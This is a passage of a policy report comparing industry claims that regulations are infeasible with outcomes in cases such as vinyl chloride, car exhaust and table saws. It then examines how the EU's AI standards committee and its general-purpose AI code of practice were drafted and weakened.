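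The Office of Technology Assessment found that the industry complied within 18 months, for about a quarter of the predicted cost. Most of the improvement came from measures OSHA had expected, such as leak repair, better ventilation and automation. Within a year of the rule, a company was also selling an important new "stripping" process that improved PVC production and reduced exposure. Production capacity shrank a little, but the predicted collapse did not happen.

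Respirators made the rule easier to meet than the version Snell had called infeasible, which relied on engineering alone. The case is also an early one. By the end of the 1970s, OSHA was publishing fuller cost analyses in time for outsiders to challenge them, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought this made such large errors less likely.

### Car exhaust

Johnson (2016) notes in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* that Chrysler's director of emission control published a paper in 1969 called "We've done the job—What's next?" The Clean Air Act of 1970 then required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) than 1970 models. This requirement is probably the most famous technology-forcing rule in American history, meaning a rule that demands more than current practice achieves to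 make firms develop the means. No existing device could meet the limits, and Congress let carmakers choose how to meet them.

The Act let the EPA grant one extra year if, among other conditions, a company had tried in good faith and the technology was still not available. Carmakers began applying in March 1972, and the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, turned them down in May. They sued, and the D.C. Circuit sent the question back to him in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The judges thought that wrongly refusing a delay could do more damage than wrongly granting one.

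The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints Ruckelshaus's second decision. Every carmaker told him that catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust after it leaves the engine, were not ready, but the companies disagreed about how far off the technology was. Chrysler expected a large share of converters to fail on the road. Ford and General Motors thought a limited launch in 1975 was possible and even desirable. Ruckelshaus gave the industry its extra year but required the limited launch that those two companies had said was possible. He set interim limits for the whole country and stricter ones for California, which bought about a tenth of new cars, so that every new passenger car sold there would need a converter.

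| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Interim national limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |

Ruckelshaus worried most about mass production. If every factory began fitting converters in the same year, a shortage of parts or a fault in assembly might stop production across the industry. A year of practice on the California cars would reduce that risk. He treated whether the converter worked as a separate question from how fast companies could build it, and he gave way only on the speed of production.

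Carmakers used the converters to meet the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits for 1975 and 1976 models, according to the White House (1975). But the full limits were postponed repeatedly. Congress delayed them by another year in 1974. In early 1975 carmakers asked for a further suspension covering 1977 models, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975). The EPA agreed after its hearings showed that converters gave off sulphuric acid. Congress then moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 models and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 models. The industry largely met the limits on those dates, five and six years after the original deadline.

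Nobody can know whether carmakers could have met the original limits in 1975, because no company had to try. The EPA was poorly placed to judge at the time. Vinsel explains in *Establishing the State of the Art* that since 1969 a legal settlement had barred carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, which left what Vinsel calls an "information vacuum". The EPA had to fill it with its own technical assessments and hearings, and it subpoenaed some of the evidence. The episode does show that the companies were too pessimistic about converters. Johnson also thinks they were unlikely to have tackled emissions at all without regulation.

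### When the doubters were right

OSHA's 1978 rule on lead cut the permitted amount in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. For secondary smelters, which recover lead from old batteries, most people involved agreed that ordinary ventilation and enclosure could get plants to about 100. To get from there to 50, OSHA was counting on new plants and new technology, including a furnace designed by a company called Bergsoe, and it gave smelters five years. The only American smelter to use the Bergsoe process went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. By 1994 most plants were still above the old limit of 200. Workers' blood lead had fallen appreciably, partly because smelters had relied on respirators and better hygiene, but most of the engineering that OSHA had called feasible was never put in place.

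Even this case does not clearly show that the doubters were right. The price of lead fell sharply after 1979, which left smelters with less money to invest. OSHA also did not strictly enforce the engineering requirement, so a smelter that could have met the limit at some expense had little reason to. The Office of Technology Assessment says that capable analysts draw very different lessons from the case.

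In 1990 California's Air Resources Board adopted the state's first electric car mandate. It required that 2% of the cars the seven largest carmakers offered for sale in the state produce no emissions from 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. The companies said that batteries good enough to sell such cars at a reasonable price would not exist in time. The board's own panel of battery specialists reached much the same view about 1998, and in 1996 the board dropped the requirements for the years before 2003. It later loosened the 2003 target as well. In 2023 roughly a quarter of new cars sold in California were electric or plug-in hybrid. The carmakers had been right about 1998, but a regulator would have been wrong to conclude from their claim that electric cars would never be feasible.

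Producers fell far short of the federal targets for cellulosic biofuel, which is made from grasses, wood and crop waste instead of grain. A 2007 law called for 100 million gallons in 2010, 500 million in 2012 and 16 billion in 2022. Commercial producers made almost none in 2010. The EPA cut the 2012 target to under 9 million gallons, and producers made about 20,000 gallons that year. In 2013 a federal appeals court threw out the reduced target because the EPA had set it high to encourage the industry. The judges also noted that the penalty fell on the wrong companies, since oil refiners had to buy the fuel or pay but did not make it and could do little to speed up production. Carmakers under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, controlled the engineering they needed to comply.

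OSHA's 1988 rule on power presses, which stamp metal parts, failed for a related reason. It allowed factories to use an electronic sensor to start the press, a method that had raised productivity in western Europe and seemed at least as safe, but it required an independent body to certify the equipment and keep re-checking it. No such body came forward. Potential certifiers feared lawsuits if a worker lost a hand, and the likely fees were too small to justify the risk. By 1994 hardly any American factory had adopted the sensor. Neither OSHA nor most commenters on the rule had predicted this, partly because the agency was relying on an economic analysis from several years earlier.

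### Rules that nobody tried

All of these comparisons leave out rules that officials dropped because industry called them infeasible, since those rules never produced an outcome to compare with the claim. This can hide bias completely. Suppose a legislature considers four measures, each of which would really cost $100 million. It receives estimates of $80 million, $120 million, $160 million and $240 million, which are 50% too high on average. The legislature drops the measures with estimates above $150 million. A researcher who later studies the two remaining measures finds that their estimated and actual costs both average $100 million, and reports that the forecasts were accurate.

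Now suppose the two dropped measures really would have cost $160 million and $240 million. The estimates for those two were then exactly right, and the screening worked as intended. The researcher would still see the same record, so the outcomes of adopted rules can't show which of the two cases occurred.

Rules with low cost estimates are more likely to pass, so the rules that pass should also tend to cost more than estimated. Harrington and colleagues found the opposite, which suggests that the pressure towards high estimates was strong enough to outweigh this effect. The evidence is weak, though, because softening or delaying a rule after its cost has been estimated also makes the overestimate look larger.

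Occasionally there is evidence about whether industry could have met a stricter option that the regulator rejected. When OSHA set its 1984 limit for ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise equipment, it rejected a limit ten times stricter that some participants wanted. About three-quarters of hospitals then voluntarily reduced exposure well below OSHA's limit, out of concern for staff and fear of lawsuits. They may not have reached the stricter limit, but many could clearly do more than the rule required. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that in at least one of the eight cases it studied, and perhaps a second, OSHA could have justified a stricter rule if it had looked harder at improvements that were already foreseeable.

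The record also depends on which rules people have studied. Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 specialists for examples. Several were sure that good evidence existed for particular rules, but the researchers could not find it.

### What experts say about AI measures

AI has so few outcomes to examine that the nearest substitute is to ask people who know the technology but would not all pay for the measures. Jonas Schuett and colleagues did this in 2023 for what they called best practices at laboratories trying to build human-level AI. Of the 92 specialists they approached, 51 responded, from laboratories, universities and civil society. Of those, 98% agreed that laboratories should carry out risk assessments before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models. Laboratory staff agreed with the proposed practices more on average than the academics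 and campaigners did, which counts against the assumption that people inside the companies will call strict measures unworkable. But respondents were judging what laboratories *should* do, and the staff answered as individuals, without committing their employers.

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) put 27 measures from the literature to 76 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. At least 91% thought each measure technically feasible. The figure was 98% for outside audits before a model's release and 99% for legal protection for whistleblowers, which requires no new technology. It was 97% for one of the strictest measures, in which a third party sets limits on risk or capability and a developer that crosses them must immediately halt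 development or deployment.

These scores are too close together to show much about which measures are harder. They are close partly because experts rated how well each measure would work and could also mark it as not yet technically feasible, so those without a firm objection had no reason to use that option. Their answers on effectiveness varied much more. Depending on the type of risk, 51% to 78% agreed that the halt thresholds would reduce it, compared with 70% to 91% for reporting safety incidents. Any doubts these experts had about the halt thresholds were mainly about whether the thresholds would help.

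Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry, too few to show whether developers' staff see feasibility differently. About four in ten came from non-profit organisations, and the lead author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. Uuk and colleagues list the shortage of industry voices among their limitations. More importantly here, they acknowledge assuming that the law would require each measure, developers would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. That assumption removes competitive pressure and the shortage of skilled people, two of the main practical objections to audits. So nearly all of these experts could call a pre-release audit technically feasible in November 2024, and commenters in California could call auditing an immature field four months later, without either group being wrong.

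Audits are also the closest AI example of a measure that a legislature adopted after industry groups called it unworkable. No audit is due in Illinois until 2028, so it is too early to say whether those groups were wrong, as industry was about vinyl chloride. OSHA's power press rule is a closer parallel, because it also depended on outside inspectors who did not yet exist. Auditors in Illinois will at least have paying customers, since large AI developers will have to hire them, whereas factories could carry on without the new sensor. But liability remains a problem. An auditor who approves a developer's compliance shortly before a serious accident may well be sued. If the fees seem too low to justify that risk, auditors may turn down the work, and the requirement could prove unworkable, as the trade associations said, for a reason that has little to do with AI.

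## Technical standards committees: membership, consensus and deference

TechNet objected to the Illinois audit partly because auditors had no national standards to apply. A law can look unworkable until a committee finishes such standards, and the text of those standards can then determine how much the law requires. The companies that will have to follow a standard usually supply many of its drafters, because they employ the engineers and can pay for their time.

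### How a standard gets written

The European Union's AI Act leaves much to such a committee. Most of its detailed duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams, while general-purpose models come under a separate code of practice. A company selling a high-risk system must reduce its risks to an acceptable level and use sufficiently representative data, but the Act gives no threshold for either. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects in its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025) that these are questions about people's rights, which legislators or judges would normally settle. The Act leaves them to harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission, the EU's executive, requests to support a law.

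The Commission sent its request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, does the drafting. In other fields, a company or a national body often proposes the work.

An expert who wants to join needs a nomination from a national standards body, which usually means paying that body a membership fee. Experts also tend to pay for their own travel. These sums are trivial for a large company, and the bigger obstacle is time. One person from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. An officer on a national AI committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five did the writing. The committee wants more help, but few people outside large companies have the time. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and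 the EU AI Act*, Davenport, who convenes one of its working groups, asks for more input on data and marks the section on measuring bias "help welcomed".

Drafting often starts with no initial text and an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies submit their internal policies because a standard close to those policies is easier for them to comply with. Existing practice is good evidence of what is feasible, but a draft built from it leaves out measures that no company has adopted yet, without anyone having to object to them.

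Drafts then circulate inside the committee. CEN and CENELEC's rules bar outsiders from seeing working documents, and participants promise not to reveal who else took part. When the committee has a finished draft, the national bodies open it to public comment, a stage called the enquiry. Those bodies, not the companies, normally cast the final votes. Because the public sees only the finished draft, outsiders cannot count how many strict proposals the committee dropped.

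The committee is supposed to work by consensus at every stage. The international standards bodies define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, after an effort to reconcile the arguments. This does not require unanimity, so a lone objector can be overruled. The convenor has considerable influence, because they judge whether opposition is substantial and whether the group has reached agreement. Participants with a salary and a travel budget can also sustain opposition more easily than volunteers can.

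### What one objection can do

Suppose six firms sit on a committee where any single objection blocks a proposal. Each firm independently objects to a mild measure with probability 0.05 and to a strict one with probability 0.2. A mild measure then has a 0.95⁶, or about 74%, chance of passing, while a strict one has a 0.8⁶, or about 26%, chance.

If it takes at least four objections from the six firms to block a proposal, roughly 98% of strict measures pass. The probabilities of exactly four, five and six firms objecting are about 1.5%, 0.15% and 0.01%.

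| Objections needed to kill a proposal | Mild measures that survive | Strict measures that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 97% | 66% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 90% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

The firms hold the same opinions in every row. Formal consensus falls between the first row and the last, depending on how the chair treats a holdout. A common test in the United States requires approval from at least two-thirds of those voting. With six voters, it would then take three objections to block a measure, and 90% of strict measures would pass.

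When every member has a veto, strict measures are less likely to pass as the committee grows. With twenty firms, 36% of mild measures pass but only about 1% of strict ones. Adding campaign groups doesn't solve this, because a veto lets them block a weak standard but not get a strong one passed. Whether blocking helps them depends on what happens if the committee agrees on nothing.

The calculation assumes that firms decide independently, which they don't. They belong to the same trade associations and face similar engineering problems. At the extreme, if all six always object together, 80% of strict measures survive whichever rule applies. That share is much higher than it would be with independent firms under a veto, and much lower than it would be with independent firms when four objections are needed.

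A single company can create this correlation by filling several seats. If its employees hold four of the six and act together, they can block a proposal by themselves under the four-objection rule, and the survival rate for strict measures falls from 98% to 80%. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries would raise their hands and voice similar opinions, and then "you realise they all have the same line manager".

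Correlated objections can also be correct. If a measure cannot work, every competent firm will notice, and the committee should drop it. A count of objections does not distinguish that case from coordinated lobbying. It also leaves out proposals that someone weakened beforehand because a veto was likely.

### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 people as members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of members, so the researchers searched mostly on LinkedIn and could not confirm every claim of membership. The Commission put the real number of experts above 200. The sample may contain too many consultants, because those who sell advice on AI rules have an obvious reason to advertise a seat on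 the committee, although Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who reported their membership.

The European Commission later told the EU's Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts, citing a questionnaire from March 2025. Two months before that questionnaire, it had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The two counts may not conflict. Corporate employees are only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, and industry reaches a majority there only if consultants are included. Some of those consultants may have called themselves independent in the questionnaire. Outsiders cannot check this because the results are on a platform that requires a login.

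The national committees matter more for the votes, and their published membership lists lean clearly towards industry. Industry holds more than half the places on the French AI committee, and civil society holds 4%. On the British committee, 2 of 89 members come from civil society. The EU funds consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business organisations to take part at the European level, where they have seats but no vote. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. They have to present the position their national committee agreed, but one expert thought they still had some leeway: "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object."

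In its answer to the Ombudsman, the Commission argued that turning legal duties into specifications requires industry expertise, and that companies are the standards' main users. It said AI providers could not take part at all if it applied the conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups. It also said that a small-business organisation convenes the working group responsible for risk and quality management, and that the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants to ANEC average €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not only AI. CEN and CENELEC said they had gone beyond their usual practice to inform the public, with a website and a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers.

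These are good reasons to include companies, but not to conceal which company an expert works for. The Commission said that before anyone required a group to disclose its composition or documents, it would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. They earn money by selling standards, and publishing a list of experts' employers would hardly threaten those sales. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of finished standards meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

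### How late standards postponed the law

A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the Commission has assessed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may comply in another way, but they then have to show that their method meets the requirements. Most will prefer to follow the standard because it is easier, so a weak standard weakens the law in practice. If there is no standard, companies still have to meet the requirements but have no safe way to prove that they have done so.

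JTC 21's standards were due in August 2025. That April, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026, the year the high-risk duties were to begin. A presentation held by the Council of the EU attributes the delay to the subject's technical complexity, the time it takes to build consensus, and a large influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC set aside part of their normal procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) said that a draft that did well at the enquiry stage could also be published without a second vote. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’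 EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key participants opposed the changes. A small group has fewer members who can block a draft, but choosing it from people who are already active favours those whose employers pay them to attend.

Legislators then postponed the deadline through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so companies gained sixteen months or one year. The preamble to the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), lists the delayed standards among the causes of a heavier compliance burden than legislators had expected.

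Slow progress in a private committee helped to postpone a legal duty for everyone, including any company that had caused the delay. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology firms of stalling on purpose, but they offered no proof, and the innocent explanations are plausible. Even so, the postponement showed companies that holding up a committee's work can delay the law, and several standards are still to come.

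The first standard, EN 18286, now has legal effect. It covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure it complies. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and companies have been able to rely on it since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard on risk management, which bears more directly on how much danger is acceptable, was still a draft in May, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry.

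### Table saws and the duty to defer

In the United States, a voluntary standard can be a legal reason not to issue a mandatory rule. Since 1981, the Consumer Product Safety Act has required the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to rely on a voluntary standard whenever it would adequately reduce the risk and most manufacturers are likely to comply. To issue its own rule, the agency must also find that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs and that no less burdensome option would adequately reduce the risk.

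In 1999 Steve Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake for table saws. The saw sends a weak electrical signal through its blade. A finger touching the blade changes the signal, which releases a spring that drives a block of aluminium into the teeth. The blade stops within about five milliseconds, so the user typically gets a nick instead of an amputation. The brake works only once and usually ruins the blade.

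Gass offered the invention to the big tool manufacturers, but they did not adopt it. They objected to the cost of redesigning their saws, the risk of false alarms, and the royalty, which would have risen to about 8% of the wholesale price. Gass thought they also feared lawsuits, since a brake on one model would make the others look defective. In 2003 he petitioned the CPSC to require this kind of protection. The next year his own company, SawStop, began selling saws with the brake, which showed that it was technically possible.

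Manufacturers had long shaped the voluntary standard for table saws, published by the safety organisation UL. Revisions in the 2000s added better guards and a riving knife, a plate behind the blade that helps stop wood being thrown back at the operator. But many users remove the guard, and a riving knife does not stop a hand from reaching the blade. After the revisions, the industry could also argue for waiting, because the CPSC had to consider whether the new standard was adequate before replacing it. Agency staff eventually found no clear fall in blade injuries. A requirement for active protection failed in a UL ballot in the mid-2010s.

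The agency still moved slowly. It opened the rulemaking in October 2011 and took the next formal step in May 2017, when it proposed a rule (CPSC, 2025). The rule would have required saws to limit a cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe standing in for a finger met the blade at one metre per second. The agency issued a revised proposal in November 2023.

Cost was a serious objection. The CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, and manufacturers warned that some customers would keep old saws or turn to more dangerous methods. But table saws caused about 54,850 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, at a cost to society of more than $4 billion, according to the consumer group in Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. In 2017 the CPSC estimated that the benefits would exceed the costs by at least hundreds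 of millions of dollars a year.

The patents were a harder problem. The proposed rule set a performance level without naming a technology, but SawStop held patents on the obvious way to reach it. When Bosch released a rival system, SawStop won a patent case, and in 2017 a federal trade body barred imports of the Bosch saw. At that point a mandatory rule could have given SawStop control of the market. This objection weakened with time. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* notes that some of the patents have since expired and that other manufacturers now sell saws with different protective systems, some using AI to recognise a hand near the blade. In February 2024 SawStop promised to share one key remaining patent if the agency adopted the rule.

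The CPSC withdrew the proposal in September 2025, 22 years after Gass's petition. It counted the withdrawal among its achievements that year, saying it "prevented a would-be table saw monopoly". The Federal Trade Commission had raised the same concern.

Deference to the voluntary standard helped delay the rule until the agency concluded, by 2017, that the standard was inadequate. A rule that takes so long has to survive several changes of leadership, but deference alone did not defeat it. The rule was rejected on grounds of cost and competition, never because it was infeasible. The agency's own figures supported the rule on cost, and SawStop's offer had largely resolved the competition concern by 2024. An independent judge might well have waited for the patent problem to ease, but would then have had less reason to drop the rule.

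### The facial-recognition talks

In 2014 the US Commerce Department invited companies and campaigners to agree on voluntary privacy rules for facial recognition. Nine privacy and consumer groups walked out in June 2015. They had asked the companies to accept, at a minimum, that people should be able to walk down a public street without a company they don't know using the technology to identify them by name, unless they had consented. The groups reported that no company or trade association in the talks would agree even to this. Illinois and Texas already required companies to get consent before collecting people's facial data, so asking for it was feasible.

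The talks went on without the campaign groups, and in 2016 the remaining participants published recommendations that did not require consent. By leaving, the groups had withheld their approval from the result, but they had also removed the sustained opposition to it. Staying might not have achieved much more, because vetoing an agreement would have left the companies with no federal rule, which suited them.

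### Committees that chose the strict option

JTC 21 rejected a proposal, backed by some of its largest participants, to adopt an existing international standard for managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard, ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who sits on both the international and the European committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that big American companies pushed for Europe to use it as its quality management standard. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. After a dispute that lasted more than a year, the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it wherever the Act required, which led to EN 18286.

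The companies had plenty of seats on the committee, but only the Commission could give them the presumption of conformity they needed. It had concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 did not satisfy the Act, so a European copy would not have brought that presumption. The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if a standard proves inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if that happened. Persuading the committee to adopt a copy would therefore have gained the companies very little. It is uncertain how much stricter the new standard will be in practice, because it mostly governs procedures, and a company can follow good procedures and still sell a harmful system.

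In 2008 the International Code Council, which publishes model building codes that American states and cities can adopt, voted to require fire sprinklers in all new houses. Home builders fought the proposal over its cost, while sprinkler manufacturers supported it. Because the council's drafting committee had recommended against it, the proposal needed a two-thirds majority, and it won about 73%. Builders could speak at the hearings, but only public officials, many of them from fire departments, could cast the final vote, and these officials would not have to pay for the sprinklers.

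The builders then took their objections to the states, where elected politicians and state boards decided which parts of the code to adopt. Most states removed the sprinkler requirement, but California and Maryland kept it.

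## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, draft by draft

Thirteen outside experts wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. AI developers had no vote on the text, but each then decided whether to sign it. This gave them a second chance to resist the code, like the one home builders had when they took their fight over sprinklers to the states. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and a final text in July 2025, so anyone can follow a strict measure from one version to the next.

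### What the code does and who wrote it

The AI Act puts some duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and heavier ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a scale that few developers had reached. Companies with systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify how much testing or security is enough. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that Article 56 assigns the detailed rules to a code of practice, which serves until harmonised standards exist.

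Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can point to the code to show that it complies with the Act, although the drafters warned that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must convince the Commission that it meets them in some other way.

The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and lack of financial interests in the matter. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. About 1,000 people took part, and the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs could accept or reject any submission, so an objector could only try to persuade them, whereas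 a single determined objector can hold up a standards committee.

The European Commission's notice, *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), gave participants only two weeks to comment in writing. The Commission's feedback form, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), asked whether to keep, edit or remove each measure. It included the question "Are there measures and/or sub-measures that are not technically feasible?" after the part on transparency and copyright, but did not define "technically feasible".

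Developers also received separate questions, including which information would cost them most to supply and which they already produced for business purposes. The second answer is a useful check on the first, because a company can hardly claim that a document it already has would be expensive to supply. But the Commission kept responses confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the two answers.

### Access to the drafters

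Developers met the chairs in separate workshops. The first took place on 23 October 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Other participants did not have a draft to read until three weeks later.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the process and published their findings in April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported list of those invited to the developers' workshops. The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings. Some could apply for a speaking slot, but most submitted questions beforehand, voted for each other's questions and reacted with emojis. Campaign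 groups got a workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the Commission had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops with all participants. The campaign groups' sources said it did not do so. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. The claim of equal opportunity is hard to reconcile with workshops that most participants could not attend.

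Google had the opposite complaint. In January 2025 it told the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the numbers, since developers made up less than a tenth of the organisations. But participants did not vote, so influence depended on how well each side could explain itself to the chairs, and developers had more time with them. There was a reasonable case for giving developers that time, because they know what a test involves and may not want to describe their security in front of hundreds of strangers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, noting that the Act did not require the Commission to include campaign groups at all.

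The Commission also hired consultants to support the process, led by Wavestone, which had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, and whoever summarises several hundred submissions can decide which objections look common. The two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest, Kroet (2025) reported that June in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Nobody has shown that the consultants slanted their summaries, and the chairs could read the original comments.

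### Outside evaluation

The table follows five strict provisions through the four versions.

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the model may add risk or the developer lacks expertise | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is similar to a safe one or no evaluator is available |
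| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Mandatory risk | Mandatory risk | Optional risk | Off the mandatory list, but developers must consider fundamental rights |
| Copyright checks on third-party data | Reasonable checks | Assurances from the supplier, or sample checks | Reasonable efforts to get information | Dropped |
| Incident reporting | Serious incidents and near misses | Serious incidents; near misses encouraged | Serious incidents | Serious incidents, with deadlines |
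| Security of model weights | No fixed level | A named benchmark | At least that benchmark or an equivalent | A goal that the developer sets |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have had developers ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office or specialist companies. This went beyond the AI Act, as The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* pointed out at the time. The Act's preamble mentions outside testing only as an alternative to testing by the developer.

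The chairs narrowed the measure five weeks later, in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They explained that developers had called the testing field "nascent", thought outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and feared "a de facto pre-approval regime", while other participants wanted mandatory testing. The new draft required outside assessment only when a developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond those already on the market, or when it lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk itself. A developer that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could do the work itself and explain why. Developers could also reject an assessor's recommendations if they recorded the disagreement.

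The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made outside assessment of systemic risk a general rule, with an exception for models that are "sufficiently safe". This sounds stricter but covers many of the same models, because developers already had to justify skipping the assessment on grounds of safety. The final text calls for outside evaluation of the model, which is narrower than the third draft's assessment of systemic risk. It also has two exemptions, described in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A developer is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by benchmark scores, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator.

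The first exemption mostly helps companies that follow the leaders, since a model that is clearly more capable than any before it has no safe equivalent. The second deals with the shortage of evaluators. Unlike California's legislators, the EU's drafters kept their requirement and excused a developer only while it could not find a qualified evaluator, so the requirement will apply more often as more evaluators become available. The weakness of this exemption is that the developer runs the search and makes the first judgement about who is qualified.

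The chairs dropped two related provisions more quietly. The first draft asked developers to describe when a release would have input from outsiders, such as the AI Office, or require their authorisation. The second draft clarified that developers did not have to involve outsiders in the decision and only had to disclose whether they did. The first draft also required any safety report sent to the AI Office to be the same one the company used for its own decisions. The chairs removed this requirement after respondents objected that it was onerous and that company lawyers might start vetting research into dangers before staff could carry it out.

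The concern about lawyers is plausible, but the rule would have prevented the kind of gap METR found between the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report, at least where the regulator was the reader. The chairs could have let companies redact the shared version, as they already allowed for published versions, while requiring the rest to be identical.

### The list of mandatory risks

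The first draft listed six risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model had to assess, including "large-scale discrimination". The digital rights group CDT (2024) asked the chairs to drop the words "large-scale" and "illegal" from the description, partly because small minorities might otherwise get less protection. The chairs kept both words and added that the category did not cover intentional misuse or the lawful exercise of free expression.

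According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft then used identical wording in confidential papers to EU governments to argue that the chairs should move large-scale, illegal discrimination to the optional list. The third draft made the change, so a developer had to assess discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of its model.

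The matching wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association's template. A drafter counting objections might therefore count one argument twice. The matching wording does not prove that the papers caused the change, because the companies had a respectable legal argument. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as badly as a new one, and the second draft had attributed the problem to a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies rather than its capabilities.

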